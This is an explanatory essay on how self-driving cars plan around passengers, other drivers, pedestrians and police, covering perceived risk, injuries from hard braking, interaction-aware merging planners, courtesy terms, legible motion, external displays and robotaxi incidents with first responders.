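To predict what someone will do, a car should use the model that predicts best, however irrational the person seems. For example, a car waiting to turn across the path of a driver at a yellow light must predict whether that driver will stop. It is less clear whether a car should use its own passenger's distorted view of risk to plan their ride.

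One view is that a car should account for felt risk because fear is unpleasant whether or not it is justified. A passenger who spends the trip gripping the seat has had a bad ride, even if the car rarely crashes. Fear can also lead people to intervene. A frightened driver in a Level 2 car may take over at a bad moment. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that Waymo passengers can press a "Pull Over" button that makes the car look for a safe place to stop. An unnecessary stop on a busy road carries some risk.

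The argument against acting on a passenger's fear is that it may make the ride more dangerous. If the car slows to well below the speed of the traffic because the passenger is nervous, other drivers have to brake or overtake. The same policy would require the car to drive faster past parked vans for a passenger who feels safe there. Few people would defend that, so the case for respecting perceived risk applies only when it makes someone more cautious.

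A second view is that the car should correct the mistake by explaining what it is doing. This could work well when the passenger lacks information. If a display shows the queue as soon as the car detects it, the passenger doesn't have to wonder for three seconds whether the car will brake. Drivers in Schwager and colleagues' simulator were similarly unhappy with a system that didn't show why it changed speed. Perceived risk may depend partly on how transparent the car is and how much control people have, as He and colleagues suggest, but they did not measure either.

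An explanation can correct a belief, but it may not change how someone weighs a risk they already understand. A passenger who thinks the chance of a loss is 4% may be happy to go after learning that it is 1%, but one who already knows it is 1% and still prefers to wait learns nothing new from the explanation. A company that wants to sell rides also has a reason to tell passengers that its cars are safer than they feel, so it may use explanations to reassure people when it shouldn't.

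It is debatable whether the second passenger is making a mistake. Minimising expected loss makes sense for a company whose cars merge millions of times, because its gains and losses average out. A passenger may never experience enough merges for that to happen, and might reasonably give up 6 seconds to avoid a small chance of a scrape. But someone who did this at every merge for years would lose more time than the scrapes would have taken, and might change their mind if they saw the total.

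The third view is that the car should respect the fear only when doing so does not reduce safety. For example, if the car starts braking 100 metres from the queue instead of 45, the passenger is less frightened and the trip takes no longer. The car reaches the queue about three seconds later, but it would have spent those seconds standing still anyway. Waiting 6 seconds at the merge is harder to judge. It may be harmless if there is room to slow down gradually, but stopping at the end of the slip road could be more dangerous than merging into the gap the car rejected.

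This third view seems the most reasonable because it doesn't require the car to determine why the passenger is afraid. The car would treat perceived risk like a spoken request, using it only to choose among paths that meet a fixed safety standard. Accurate explanations can help too. But the approach works only if the safety standard covers everyone the manoeuvre could hurt, including the people in the car.

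### When caution hurts the people inside

On 27 August 2026, the technology news site TechCrunch reported on injuries to the test drivers who sit in cars run by Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, while the companies develop their software. TechCrunch had obtained the data from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) summarises the findings, saying that companies reported at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains.

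One Waymo car braked so hard after detecting children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, another driver, in Phoenix, could not work for more than 150 days after a car braked for no clear reason. BGR also says Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking. Zoox's test drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, often because the software had detected something that wasn't there.

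These figures don't show how often such injuries happen, because they don't include how far the cars drove. Engadget notes that the data are also incomplete, since companies have to report only certain injuries. The figures also don't show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. The same article cites a report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, that Waymo's taxis had about 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025. However, a crash count can leave out a driver who gets whiplash when the car brakes and hits nothing.

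The two injuries that led to long absences from work call for different remedies. Braking hard for children may have been the right decision even though it injured the driver, and how to divide risk between people inside and outside the car is partly an ethical question. Engineers can usefully ask whether the car could have detected the children sooner and braked more gently. Braking hard for something that isn't there, however, can injure the driver without protecting anyone.

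Part of the problem may lie in the objective function. Suppose the car detects what might be a loose tyre in the road, and the engineers have set illustrative penalties of 1,000 units for hitting a real tyre and 10 units for braking hard, which might hurt the occupants. A planner that minimises the expected penalty brakes hard if the chance that the tyre is real is above 1%, because 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If the engineers leave out the penalty for harm to the occupants, the planner brakes hard however unlikely the tyre is.

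Making the planner more cautious can make this worse. If it averages the worst 5% of outcomes but still treats a hard stop as a fixed penalty of 10 units, it brakes whenever an object has more than a 0.05% chance of being real, a threshold 20 times lower than before. The fixed penalty also hides the rare but serious outcomes of braking, such as an injury that keeps someone off work for months. A planner that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes needs to do so for braking as well as for hitting the tyre.

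A car should also account for the risk to people behind it. The Washington Times (2024) reported in May that the US road-safety regulator had opened an investigation into Zoox after its cars braked suddenly and two motorcycles ran into the back of them. If a motorcycle is close behind and the object ahead is probably a shadow, the safest response may be to slow down gently while the sensors collect more data.

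## How does a car plan around people who react to it?

The merge example has so far treated the gaps in traffic as fixed. On a busy motorway, a gap often appears because a driver sees a car on the slip road and eases off. If the planner leaves out such reactions, the car may pass up a merge that the other driver would have made room for, but it may also move over when nobody is making room if the planner assumes that drivers will always react this way.

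### Why predicting first and planning second can leave a car stuck

In the common design, the software makes its predictions before the planner compares paths, so the predictions are the same for every path the planner considers.

Suppose a self-driving car is merging from a slip road into a lane where the cars are 1.6 seconds apart, and its planner requires at least 1 second of headway both in front and behind (illustrative numbers, ignoring the car's length). The car needs a 2-second gap, so if the planner predicts that every driver will hold their speed, the car waits at the end of the slip road until the traffic thins out. A human driver would start to move over, and the driver behind would usually drop back by the missing 0.4 seconds.

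Trautman and Krause (2010) named the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner rates every path forward as unsafe, even though a workable one usually exists. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary evasive manoeuvres.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that better predictions of each person's path would not be enough to get a robot through a crowd. The further ahead the software predicts, the larger the area where each person might be, and in a crowd these areas soon cover all the free space. But even a perfect forecast leaves no room between people walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, so the robot has to go around them, although they would have let it through. One robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people; its planner had no model of how people make room for each other.

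Trautman tested this in 488 runs through a university cafeteria at busy times. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, a robot that modelled this cooperation did about as well as one steered remotely by a person. A planner that predicted each person separately was slower and behaved unsafely more than three times as often. However, a cafeteria robot moves slowly, and its mistakes are much less serious than a car's.

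Cars face a similar problem when they turn across oncoming traffic. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) notes that a car can wait for every oncoming vehicle to pass in light traffic, but a congested junction may never fully clear. It also cites an analysis of Californian crashes involving autonomous cars, in which human drivers rear-ended the autonomous car in 57% of cases. That figure fits the idea that hesitant cars surprise people, but it doesn't show how often the same drivers would have hit a human-driven car.

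### Including the other driver's response in the plan

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, proposed a planner that predicts a different response to each of the car's possible plans. They first use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the driver's objective function from recorded driving. The planner then solves one optimisation problem inside another:

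driver's response to a plan = the driving that gives the driver the highest reward, given that plan

car's choice = the plan that gives the car the highest reward, given the driver's response to it

The table shows how this changes the decision at a merge. The costs are illustrative, in units equivalent to a second of delay.

| Car's plan | Driver's response | Cost to the car | Cost to the driver |
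|---|---|---|---|
| Edge in | Slow down | 1 | 2 |
| Edge in | Hold speed | 50 | 40 |
| Wait | Slow down | 6 | 2 |
| Wait | Hold speed | 6 | 0 |

A planner that predicts first assumes the driver will hold their speed whatever the car does. The car's penalty is then 50 for edging in and 6 for waiting, so it waits. A response-aware planner calculates that the driver will slow down if the car edges in, because the driver's penalty is 2 for slowing and 40 for a near miss. The car's penalty for edging in is therefore only 1, so it edges in.

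This depends heavily on the driver having noticed the car. If the probability that the driver is looking at their phone and holds their speed is q, edging in has an expected cost of 1 + 49q, which is less than 6 only if q is below about 10%. If holding speed would cause a serious crash with a cost of 5,000, q has to be below 0.1%.

The car can try to learn about another driver before it commits to a plan. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, added a reward for learning about the driver. The car then makes small movements, such as inching forward at an intersection, that an attentive driver would respond to differently from a distracted one. This worked significantly better than passively watching the driver.

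In a 2016 paper by Sadigh and colleagues, the planner generated manoeuvres that the researchers hadn't programmed by hand. It could merge in front of a driver to make them slow down, block two lanes to make them switch to a third, or back up slightly at an intersection so that they would go first. The user study suggested that the car could change people's driving in the intended ways.

However, the evidence from people is limited. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) reviews the tests in the 2018 paper, in which eight participants drove in a simulator that showed the road from above. The researchers who ran the tests judged the interactions mostly by looking at averaged paths, and systematically analysed only broad outcomes, such as whether the person yielded.

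*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this kind of planning as a leader–follower game, in which the car chooses first and the driver responds. But a driver could reason the same way and hold their speed, expecting the car to wait. If both act as the leader, they nearly collide, as in the second row of the table.

Schwarting and colleagues instead have all the vehicles choose at the same time. Their software looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. This removes the car's built-in advantage, but the example has two such equilibria. Either the car edges in and the driver slows down, or the car waits and the driver holds their speed. The mathematics alone doesn't determine which will happen, so knowing something about the driver helps.

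### Estimating how considerate a driver is

Many drivers slow down for a merging car even when they could easily keep going. A model in which everyone minimises only their own delay can't explain this. Schwarting and colleagues therefore borrowed social value orientation from psychology, where it measures how much weight a person gives to others' outcomes relative to their own. They express it as an angle, φ (phi):

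utility = cos φ × own outcome + sin φ × other's outcome

A person at 0 degrees, whom psychologists call egoistic or individualistic, considers only their own outcome. A person at 45 degrees, whom they call prosocial, weighs both outcomes equally. A purely altruistic person, at 90 degrees, considers only the other's outcome. The angle can also be negative, as with a competitive person at −45 degrees, who gains from the other's loss.

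Suppose a driver on the motorway can keep going, which costs them nothing but costs the merging car 5 seconds, or yield, which costs them 3 seconds and the merging car nothing. As outcomes for the driver and the merging car, going gives (0, −5) and yielding gives (−3, 0). These numbers are illustrative too. The utility of going is −5 sin φ and the utility of yielding is −3 cos φ, so the driver yields when

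5 sin φ > 3 cos φ, or tan φ > 0.6

which means φ is above about 31 degrees.

| φ | Utility of going | Utility of yielding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −45° (competitive) | 3.54 | −2.12 | Go |
| 0° (egoistic) | 0 | −3.00 | Go |
| 20° | −1.71 | −2.82 | Go |
| 45° (prosocial) | −3.54 | −2.12 | Yield |
| 90° (altruistic) | −5.00 | 0 | Yield |

The same driver may yield at one merge and not at another. If yielding delayed them by only 1 second, the threshold would fall to about 11 degrees. Because the threshold depends on the estimated outcomes, an error in those outcomes also causes an error in the estimate of φ. If yielding delays the driver by 1 second but the software assumes 3, it will infer that anyone who yields has an angle above 31 degrees, although an angle of 12 degrees would have been enough.

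To estimate φ, Schwarting and colleagues' software tries many candidate angles. For each one, it calculates the path the driver would take if they had that angle and compares it with the driver's actual path. The closer the match, the more likely the angle. The software repeats this as the interaction develops.

They tested the method on 92 merges onto a congested American motorway, taken from NGSIM, a US government collection of recorded traffic. Their baseline predicted each vehicle's path by treating the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes.

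| Method | Squared position error, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| No interaction (baseline) | 1.000 |
| Interaction, with every driver egoistic | 0.947 |
| Interaction, with the best constant φ for each merge | 0.821 |
| Interaction, with φ updated during the merge | 0.753 |

The full method therefore reduced the error by about 25%. About 5 percentage points came from modelling the interaction at all, and the rest from φ. The measure squares each error, so large misses count heavily. The typical error in distance (the square root of the average squared error) fell by about 13%. The researchers also learned the drivers' reward functions from NGSIM data, so results from other roads would make the method more convincing.

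The angle φ seems to describe what a driver is doing at the moment, and it isn't clear that it also measures their character. In one merge, the driver on the motorway looked egoistic at first, more prosocial a few seconds later when they dropped back, and egoistic again after closing the gap. Merging drivers also had significantly more competitive angles than the other drivers, and people presumably don't change personality when they enter a slip road. The angle may be enough for predicting the next few seconds, but it would be a mistake to label someone a selfish driver because of one merge.

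The estimate can also come late. In a simulated merge where the other driver's true angle was 80 degrees, the software couldn't estimate it well until the two cars began to affect each other, because considerate and selfish drivers drive in much the same way before then.

### How much should the other driver's delay count?

A planner can predict a driver's response accurately and still treat that driver badly. In the merge table, the car edges in to save 5 seconds, and the driver loses 2. If the driver lost 30 by slowing down, they would slow down anyway, because they would lose 40 in a near miss. The planner would still edge in, saving its passenger 5 seconds while the driver lost 30. It uses the driver's losses to predict what they will do, but its own objective function doesn't include those losses.

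*Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) makes this criticism of Sadigh and colleagues' planner, and proposes one that maximises a combination of both vehicles' rewards. In its user study, 21 people and a simulated car had to merge into each other's lanes, with the car set to six levels of selfishness. Both vehicles merged faster when the car balanced the two rewards. Taking the other driver's reward into account doesn't always slow a car down, because two vehicles that both try to go first can lose time in a standoff.

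Schwarting and colleagues let the car have its own φ, which a user could set or the software could change with the situation. They suggest that a prosocial φ may be desirable for a cooperative car, but that the car could become more competitive when merging, as people do.

A courtesy term is a more selective way to include the other driver. It charges the car only for the extra cost it imposes on someone:

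total cost = car's own cost + λ × max(0, driver's cost under the plan − driver's baseline cost)

Here λ (lambda) is the weight given to courtesy. With λ at 1, if edging in makes the driver lose 2 seconds, its total cost is 1 + 2 = 3 and the car still goes. If the driver would lose 30 seconds, the total is 31 and the car waits. Adding a courtesy term to a model of human drivers also brings its paths closer to those recorded in American traffic, which suggests that people drive with some courtesy.

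The designer has to choose the baseline, the situation in which the car counts as causing no extra burden. It could be a road without the car, the car carrying on as it was, or the car doing whatever would help the other driver most. As an illustration, suppose λ is 1 and the car is travelling slowly in front of a faster driver. Staying in lane doesn't delay the car but delays the driver by 4 seconds. Moving over delays the car by 2 seconds and the driver by 1.

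| Baseline | Driver's baseline cost | Total cost of staying | Total cost of moving over | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car is not there | 0 | 4 | 3 | Move over |
| The car carries on as it was | 4 | 0 | 2 | Stay |
| The car helps as much as it can | 1 | 3 | 2 | Move over |

If the baseline is the car continuing as it was, a car that is already in the way has no reason to move. This happens because the "max" in the formula doesn't reward the car for leaving the driver better off than the baseline. Without the "max", the baseline would shift both totals by the same amount, without affecting the choice.

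Choosing a baseline therefore means deciding what other drivers are entitled to expect. Measuring from an empty road makes the car count any delay that its presence causes, including delay that every road user has to accept from others. One reasonable option is to measure from what a driver could expect under right-of-way rules. A driver already on the motorway has priority over a merging car, so the car would have to count the full delay it caused that driver.

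### Is influencing other drivers a form of manipulation?

A planner that blocks two lanes to make another driver use a third is directing that driver without their consent. The driver doesn't know the car's goal and can't easily refuse, since refusing may cause a crash.

The usual reply is that all drivers influence each other. People nudge into a lane to get others to make room, and a car that freezes on a slip road also affects everyone behind it. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* presents the goal as influencing people towards safer outcomes.

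This reply shows that influence can't be the problem in itself, but it doesn't excuse every way of using it. A car that backs up to let someone go first gives them accurate information, because it will wait, whereas one that edges forward only to test a driver's attention misleads them and may make them brake unnecessarily. A courtesy term would penalize the car for causing that braking, but it wouldn't make the signal accurate. A company could do more by ruling out movements that misrepresent the car's plan and by publishing the rules its cars follow when they make others give way.

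### Would people take advantage of a car that always yields?

If courtesy makes a car predictable, selfish drivers may learn to cut in front of it. Suppose, as before, that yielding delays a driver by 3 seconds and that a near miss is as bad for them as a 40-second delay. A driver who considers only their own outcome does better by going if they believe the car will yield more than 92.5% of the time, because the expected loss from a near miss is then less than 0.075 × 40 = 3 seconds.

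Two things might limit this. First, many people don't behave this way even when they could. Schwarting and colleagues report that about half of people are prosocial in psychologists' measurements, and a prosocial driver would yield in the earlier example without any threat. But those measurements are of how people weigh outcomes for other people, and a driver who sees an empty taxi may reason that delaying it harms nobody. The −5 in the example then becomes 0, and the driver wouldn't yield at any angle below 90 degrees.

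The car can also estimate φ and be less accommodating to drivers who look selfish. It could edge forward to claim its turn and stop if the other driver doesn't yield. However, people may learn that it always stops, and then edging forward would no longer work. A car that refuses any risk of a collision will probably have to let some drivers take advantage of it, but losing a few seconds is usually better than risking a collision.

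### What if people drive differently around automated cars?

Datasets such as NGSIM contain recordings of people driving around other people. If people drive differently around automated cars, a model fitted to those data will predict the wrong responses. According to Scarì and colleagues, several field and simulator experiments have found that drivers tend to follow automated cars more closely, accept shorter gaps in front of them, or feel more comfortable near them. Drivers often seem to do this because they assume the car is predictable or trust its abilities. At a merge, the same assumption could lead a driver to hold their speed, confident that the car will back off.

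A car can correct its model of people as it drives, as Schwarting and colleagues do by updating φ, their measure of how considerate a driver is. This helps if people differ from the model only in that respect, but not if their beliefs about what the car will do differ from those the model assumes, because it has no parameter for those beliefs. The better remedy is to collect data on how people respond to automated cars and keep it up to date, since their behaviour may change as the cars become familiar.

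Learned traffic models make better use of such data and have changed how researchers build and test these planners. Popular simulators typically control the surrounding vehicles with simple rules or replay recorded paths, according to a 2026 survey by Rahmani and colleagues. A replayed driver can't slow down for a merging car that wasn't in the original recording, so replays can't test whether a planner handles other drivers' reactions well.

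Newer methods train neural networks on large collections of real driving. At each step, after the car being tested has moved, the network sets each simulated vehicle's next action, so the traffic reacts to the car. Some systems use one network to move all the vehicles together, while others use a separate network for each vehicle. Neither kind needs an engineer to describe drivers with a short list of features and an angle, and learned models can reproduce more of the variety in real driving than simple rules can.

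But a network that imitates recordings well may still be wrong about what a new manoeuvre would cause. Rahmani and colleagues call getting this right "counterfactual validity under intervention", and list it among the requirements that earlier surveys had not fully addressed. For example, people on slip roads often wait for the driver behind to start making room before they merge. Suppose, for illustration, that the driver behind slowed down in 95% of recorded merges, but would do so only 70% of the time if a car merged without waiting. A network could learn from the recordings that merging makes people slow down, and so overestimate how often they would slow down for a car that didn't wait.

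With the costs in the merge table, a planner that used the 95% figure would calculate an expected cost of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 for edging in and would do so. The true expected cost would be 15.7, much worse than waiting. Recording more merges of the same kind would reduce the statistical uncertainty around the 95% without correcting it. Researchers need recordings in which cars merged in front of drivers who hadn't already made room, or experiments with real people.

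### Testing the planner on the people around it

Experiments of this kind have been rare. Scarì and colleagues found that researchers who develop interactive planners mostly evaluate them on measures such as speed, safety margins and computing time, often without any human drivers. They proposed a four-part framework and applied it to a version of Sadigh and colleagues' 2018 planner.

| Part of the framework | What it covers | Measure in the case study |
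|---|---|---|
| Interaction effect | The driver's trust, comfort and sense of safety | Perceived safety, which drivers reported with buttons on the steering wheel |
| Interaction perception | Whether the car seems understandable, predictable and socially appropriate | A questionnaire after the drives |
| Interaction effort | The mental and physical work of dealing with the car | Time spent looking at the other vehicle |
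| Interaction ability | How well the car adapts to people and completes its task | Collisions, and which vehicle went first |

Twenty people took part in pairs, wearing virtual-reality headsets and driving in the same simulated merge. Each person drove 40 trials, half against the other participant and half against the automated car. The researchers told them that they would only drive against each other, so that their opinions of automated cars wouldn't affect the results.

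The automated car did fairly well on the traditional measures. The merging order differed only slightly from that in merges between two people, although participants on the slip road merged ahead of the automated car significantly less often than ahead of a person. Eleven collisions happened in the trials with the automated car and three in the trials between people. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but 14 collisions are too few to show that the car was as safe as a human driver.

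The differences were larger on the other measures. People spent significantly longer looking at the automated car, which Scarì and colleagues interpret as a higher workload. They also generally felt safe less often by the end of these merges. Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that vehicles of certain colours behaved differently. Some described the automated ones as hard to read or aggressive, and one said a green car "didn't know what he wanted to do".

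These results apply to one planner, which the researchers had to adjust for their simulator and which may have driven more awkwardly than a well-tuned one. The participants had no mirrors, most were students or researchers at the same technical university, and the colours may have encouraged them to look for differences. Even so, the experiment shows the value of asking the other drivers, because a developer who looked only at who merged first would have missed most of what bothered those drivers.

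Their reactions also varied. Of the 13 people who noticed a difference, seven said they became more cautious, for example by leaving more space or letting the car go ahead. Five said they took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get in front. A planner built around one typical response to its merge would mispredict many of these drivers, and mistakes about those who speed up are the most dangerous.

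## How do people and the car signal what they will do?

Some participants in Scarì and colleagues' simulated merges found the automated car hard to interpret. Road users show what they will do mostly by how they move, and sometimes with lights, horns, hand gestures and glances. A driverless car has to send signals that strangers understand immediately, and must also interpret the signals people send back.

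### Reading a car by its movement

Portouli, Nathanael and Marmaras (2014) asked drivers on a ring road around Athens to comment aloud on the traffic. Of 929 remarks, 360 were about other people's social behaviour, and in 90 of those the drivers anticipated what someone intended to do. One driver watched the car behind because it had sped up and its driver might want to change lane.

Pedestrians can read an automated car's movements in the same way. A car that slows well before a crossing is probably going to stop, and one that moves towards the middle of the road is probably going round something. A car that creeps forward is usually about to go. Waymo's head of design, Ryan Powell, says in Michigan Public's *Why does it feel so weird to ride in a driverless car?* that its cars may "nudge a little bit forward" at a junction to show that they are about to turn.

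Legible motion is motion chosen so that an observer can infer the goal early. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish it from predictable motion, which is what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal. They score a movement by how confident an observer would be of the true goal at each moment, with early moments counting for more:

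legibility = weighted average over time of P(true goal | movement so far)

Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second is 40 metres from a crossing and is going to stop for a pedestrian. It can brake gently now, or keep its speed for 2 seconds and then brake twice as hard. The table gives the pedestrian's estimate of the chance that the car will stop. All the numbers are illustrative, and the first three seconds have weights of 3, 2 and 1.

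| Braking starts | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 metres away | 65% | 85% | 95% | 77% |
| 20 metres away | 50% | 50% | 70% | 53% |

The early braking is more legible, but the car takes 8 seconds to reach the crossing instead of 6. If the pedestrian was only waiting for a friend, the car has slowed down for nothing. A planner can include legibility in its objective function, with a preference weight that balances it against delay.

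Creeping forward is harder to read because the same movement can have different causes. The car may be about to turn, its sensors may need a better view round a parked van, or a response-aware planner may be testing whether a driver will give way.

When a human driver's movements are ambiguous, a pedestrian can look for a nod, or notice that the driver is looking at a phone. These clues are missing when the driver's seat is empty, and they can mislead when someone is sitting there but the software is driving. In a Level 3 car, the person behind the wheel may be reading while the software brakes for the crossing, or may smile at a pedestrian the software hasn't detected.

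### Do external displays help?

Some designers want to replace the driver's nod with a display on the outside of the car. De Clercq, Dietrich and colleagues (2019) tested this in *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles* by putting 28 people in virtual-reality headsets at the side of a simulated road. The approaching vehicles either stopped or drove on, and had either no display or one of four: front brake lights, a moving light, a smile or the word "walk". Participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross.

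When a vehicle was going to stop, people felt safe for more of the time if it had a display. They immediately understood the display that showed a word, but had to learn what the other three meant.

A test with a real van was less encouraging. In *Evaluation of Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication Displays for Autonomous Vehicles*, Clamann, Aubert and Cummings (2017) tested displays that advised people whether to cross or showed the vehicle's speed. Many participants thought driverless cars would need extra displays, but most crossed as people do in front of ordinary vehicles, relying on cues such as the van's distance.

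The two results are compatible. The headset study measured how safe people felt, and a display may well reassure someone before they can see the car slowing down. The van study looked at how people crossed, where the vehicle's distance mattered more than the display. A display therefore seems a useful addition to early braking but a poor substitute for it.

Because everyone nearby can see a display, it can also mislead people it isn't meant for, a problem that a nod mostly avoids. Suppose a car stops for a woman on the near kerb and displays "walk". A man on the far kerb sees the word too and steps out, but the first lane he has to cross belongs to oncoming traffic, and a van is approaching in it. The car's software determines what the car will do, but it can't predict with certainty what the van driver will do.

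A display that describes what the car is doing ("stopping") is safer than one that tells people what to do ("walk"), because it doesn't imply that other vehicles will stop too. But it can still mislead pedestrians, since a taxi may stop to pick up a passenger and then move off just as someone steps in front of it.

### How software interprets gestures and gaze

To recognise a gesture, software typically finds a person's joints, such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists, in each camera image. A neural network then uses the joints' movement over a second or two to estimate the probability of each possible gesture, such as a raised palm or a beckoning arm. The direction of the head or eyes helps the software estimate whether a pedestrian has noticed the car.

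A gesture or look doesn't reliably show what a person wants. Someone who raises a palm at the kerb may be signalling the car to go on, thanking it, or hailing it as a taxi. A pedestrian who looks straight at the car may plan to wait for it or may expect it to stop.

People inside the car can help with such judgements. In a simulator prototype that Wang and colleagues described in 2021, the person in the car looks at a vehicle that seems about to cut in and presses a button or says "watch out". The planner then gives more weight to slowing down or changing lanes and shows its revised plan on a display. This is a soft dependency because the car can drive without the help.

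### Why a police officer's wave is hard

When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, drivers are supposed to follow the officer. Software has to establish that the wave means "go", that it is meant for this car and not the one behind, and that the person has the authority to give it. Suppose, for illustration, that the software assigns these probabilities of 90%, 80% and 95%. If they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68%.

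Whether that is enough depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the probability that the instruction is real and meant for the car, the car should obey when

(1 − p) × cost of obeying a false instruction < p × cost of ignoring a real one

| Situation | Cost of obeying a false instruction | Cost of ignoring a real one | Obey if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, officer waves "go" | 100 | 5 | about 95% |
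| Red light, officer waves "go", ambulance stuck behind | 100 | 500 | about 17% |
| Green light, officer signals "stop" | 5 | 100 | about 5% |

At 68%, the car should wait in the first case and go in the second, although the gesture is the same. If the software misses the ambulance, the car will stay where it is, which looks cautious but is wrong. Stopping on weak evidence is usually sensible, but it lets anyone hold up a car by raising a hand.

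A car can ask a remote assistant for guidance, but that takes time, and many cars may ask at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. A Waymo lawyer explained in Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) that the company's cars request remote guidance at dark traffic lights, and that these requests quickly overwhelmed the staff. She said the company had learned that cars sometimes need to proceed without an answer, treating the junction as a four-way stop. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times on the day of the power cut.

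Remote assistants also make mistakes. In January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus but drove past it after a remote assistant gave it wrong information, according to Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*. Waymo has continued to have trouble with school buses' flashing red lights and stop arms, even though these signals are far more standardised than a wave. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November the regulator began examining whether the company's software fix had worked, because most of the violations came after it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

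### Interference with first responders

In a letter dated 8 July 2026, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), told developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders". It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

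The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". It told developers to put resources into fixing the problem immediately, said it would schedule meetings with them by the end of the month, and warned that it would use its enforcement powers. The letter doesn't name any company or set a test that cars must pass. It also doesn't give the number of incidents, so it doesn't show how common the problem is or how driverless cars compare with human drivers, who also get in the way of ambulances.

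In Austin on 1 March, a Waymo trying to make a U-turn blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) describes how a police officer scanned a QR code on the car to reach the company, then switched off the automated driving system and moved the car. The officer had to do this because there was no driver he could tell to back up.

Police sometimes give instructions without using standard signs. On 6 November, for example, the California Highway Patrol held back motorway traffic behind patrol cars while officers cleared debris. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars, and officers swerved into the gap to stop it. The other drivers understood that the row of patrol cars meant "stay behind us", even where there was room to pass.

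Two weeks later in Phoenix, an officer strung police tape between a pole and the back of a patrol car, in front of a stopped Waymo. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, Waymo says that the tape came loose and fell, and that the car inched forward. The officer then stepped in front of the car and signalled by hand for it to stop, which it did. A person would probably have realised that the fallen tape still marked a closed road.

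Even with better gesture recognition, someone has to decide who may override the car and how. An opinion piece in Streetsblog argues that manufacturers should have to list situations in which ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions, and demonstrate what the car does in each. It also calls for defined limits on what a remote assistant can authorise. In California, Centrum.cz reports, rules that took effect in July 2026 require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to get their cars out of an area within two minutes of being ordered to clear it.

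### When automated cars meet each other

Developers have mostly built automated cars to interpret people, but in some cities these cars now often meet each other. In late October 2026 a bystander filmed three of them stuck on a narrow Austin street with parked cars on both sides. The fullest description is in *誰會讓路？* from 世界新聞網, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States. A Tesla Cybercab was stuck behind a parked car. A Waymo heading the same way had moved into the middle of the road and met an oncoming Zoox. The Zoox backed up little by little until a parked car behind it blocked its way. The Waymo kept moving towards the Zoox, although there seemed to be room to pass. The video ends before the cars separate.

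Nobody has established why this happened. Some viewers guessed that the Waymo's software had mistaken the front of the Zoox for its back and was following it. *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a post on the portal 凤凰网, blames rival companies' software for being unable to negotiate, but offers no evidence. It also says the Cybercab was the car that reversed, which contradicts the other account.

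The second stand-off came in early November, also in Austin. A passenger in a Cybercab posted photographs of a Waymo stopped nose to nose with his car and another Waymo close behind. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* that, according to the passenger, the first Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane. If so, the stand-off began with an ordinary driving error, and it isn't clear that the cars misread each other.

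Rivalry between companies can't be the whole explanation for such jams. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* describes three Waymos that blocked a dead-end street, two of them with their front ends almost touching. Automated cars from different companies also get past each other without trouble, but few people post videos of that. Tesla published clips in October of its robotaxis stopping for a Waymo and for a car from Avride, according to Infobae's *En video* (2026). Those clips were publicity for Tesla's safety report, so they are weak evidence of how often such meetings go well.

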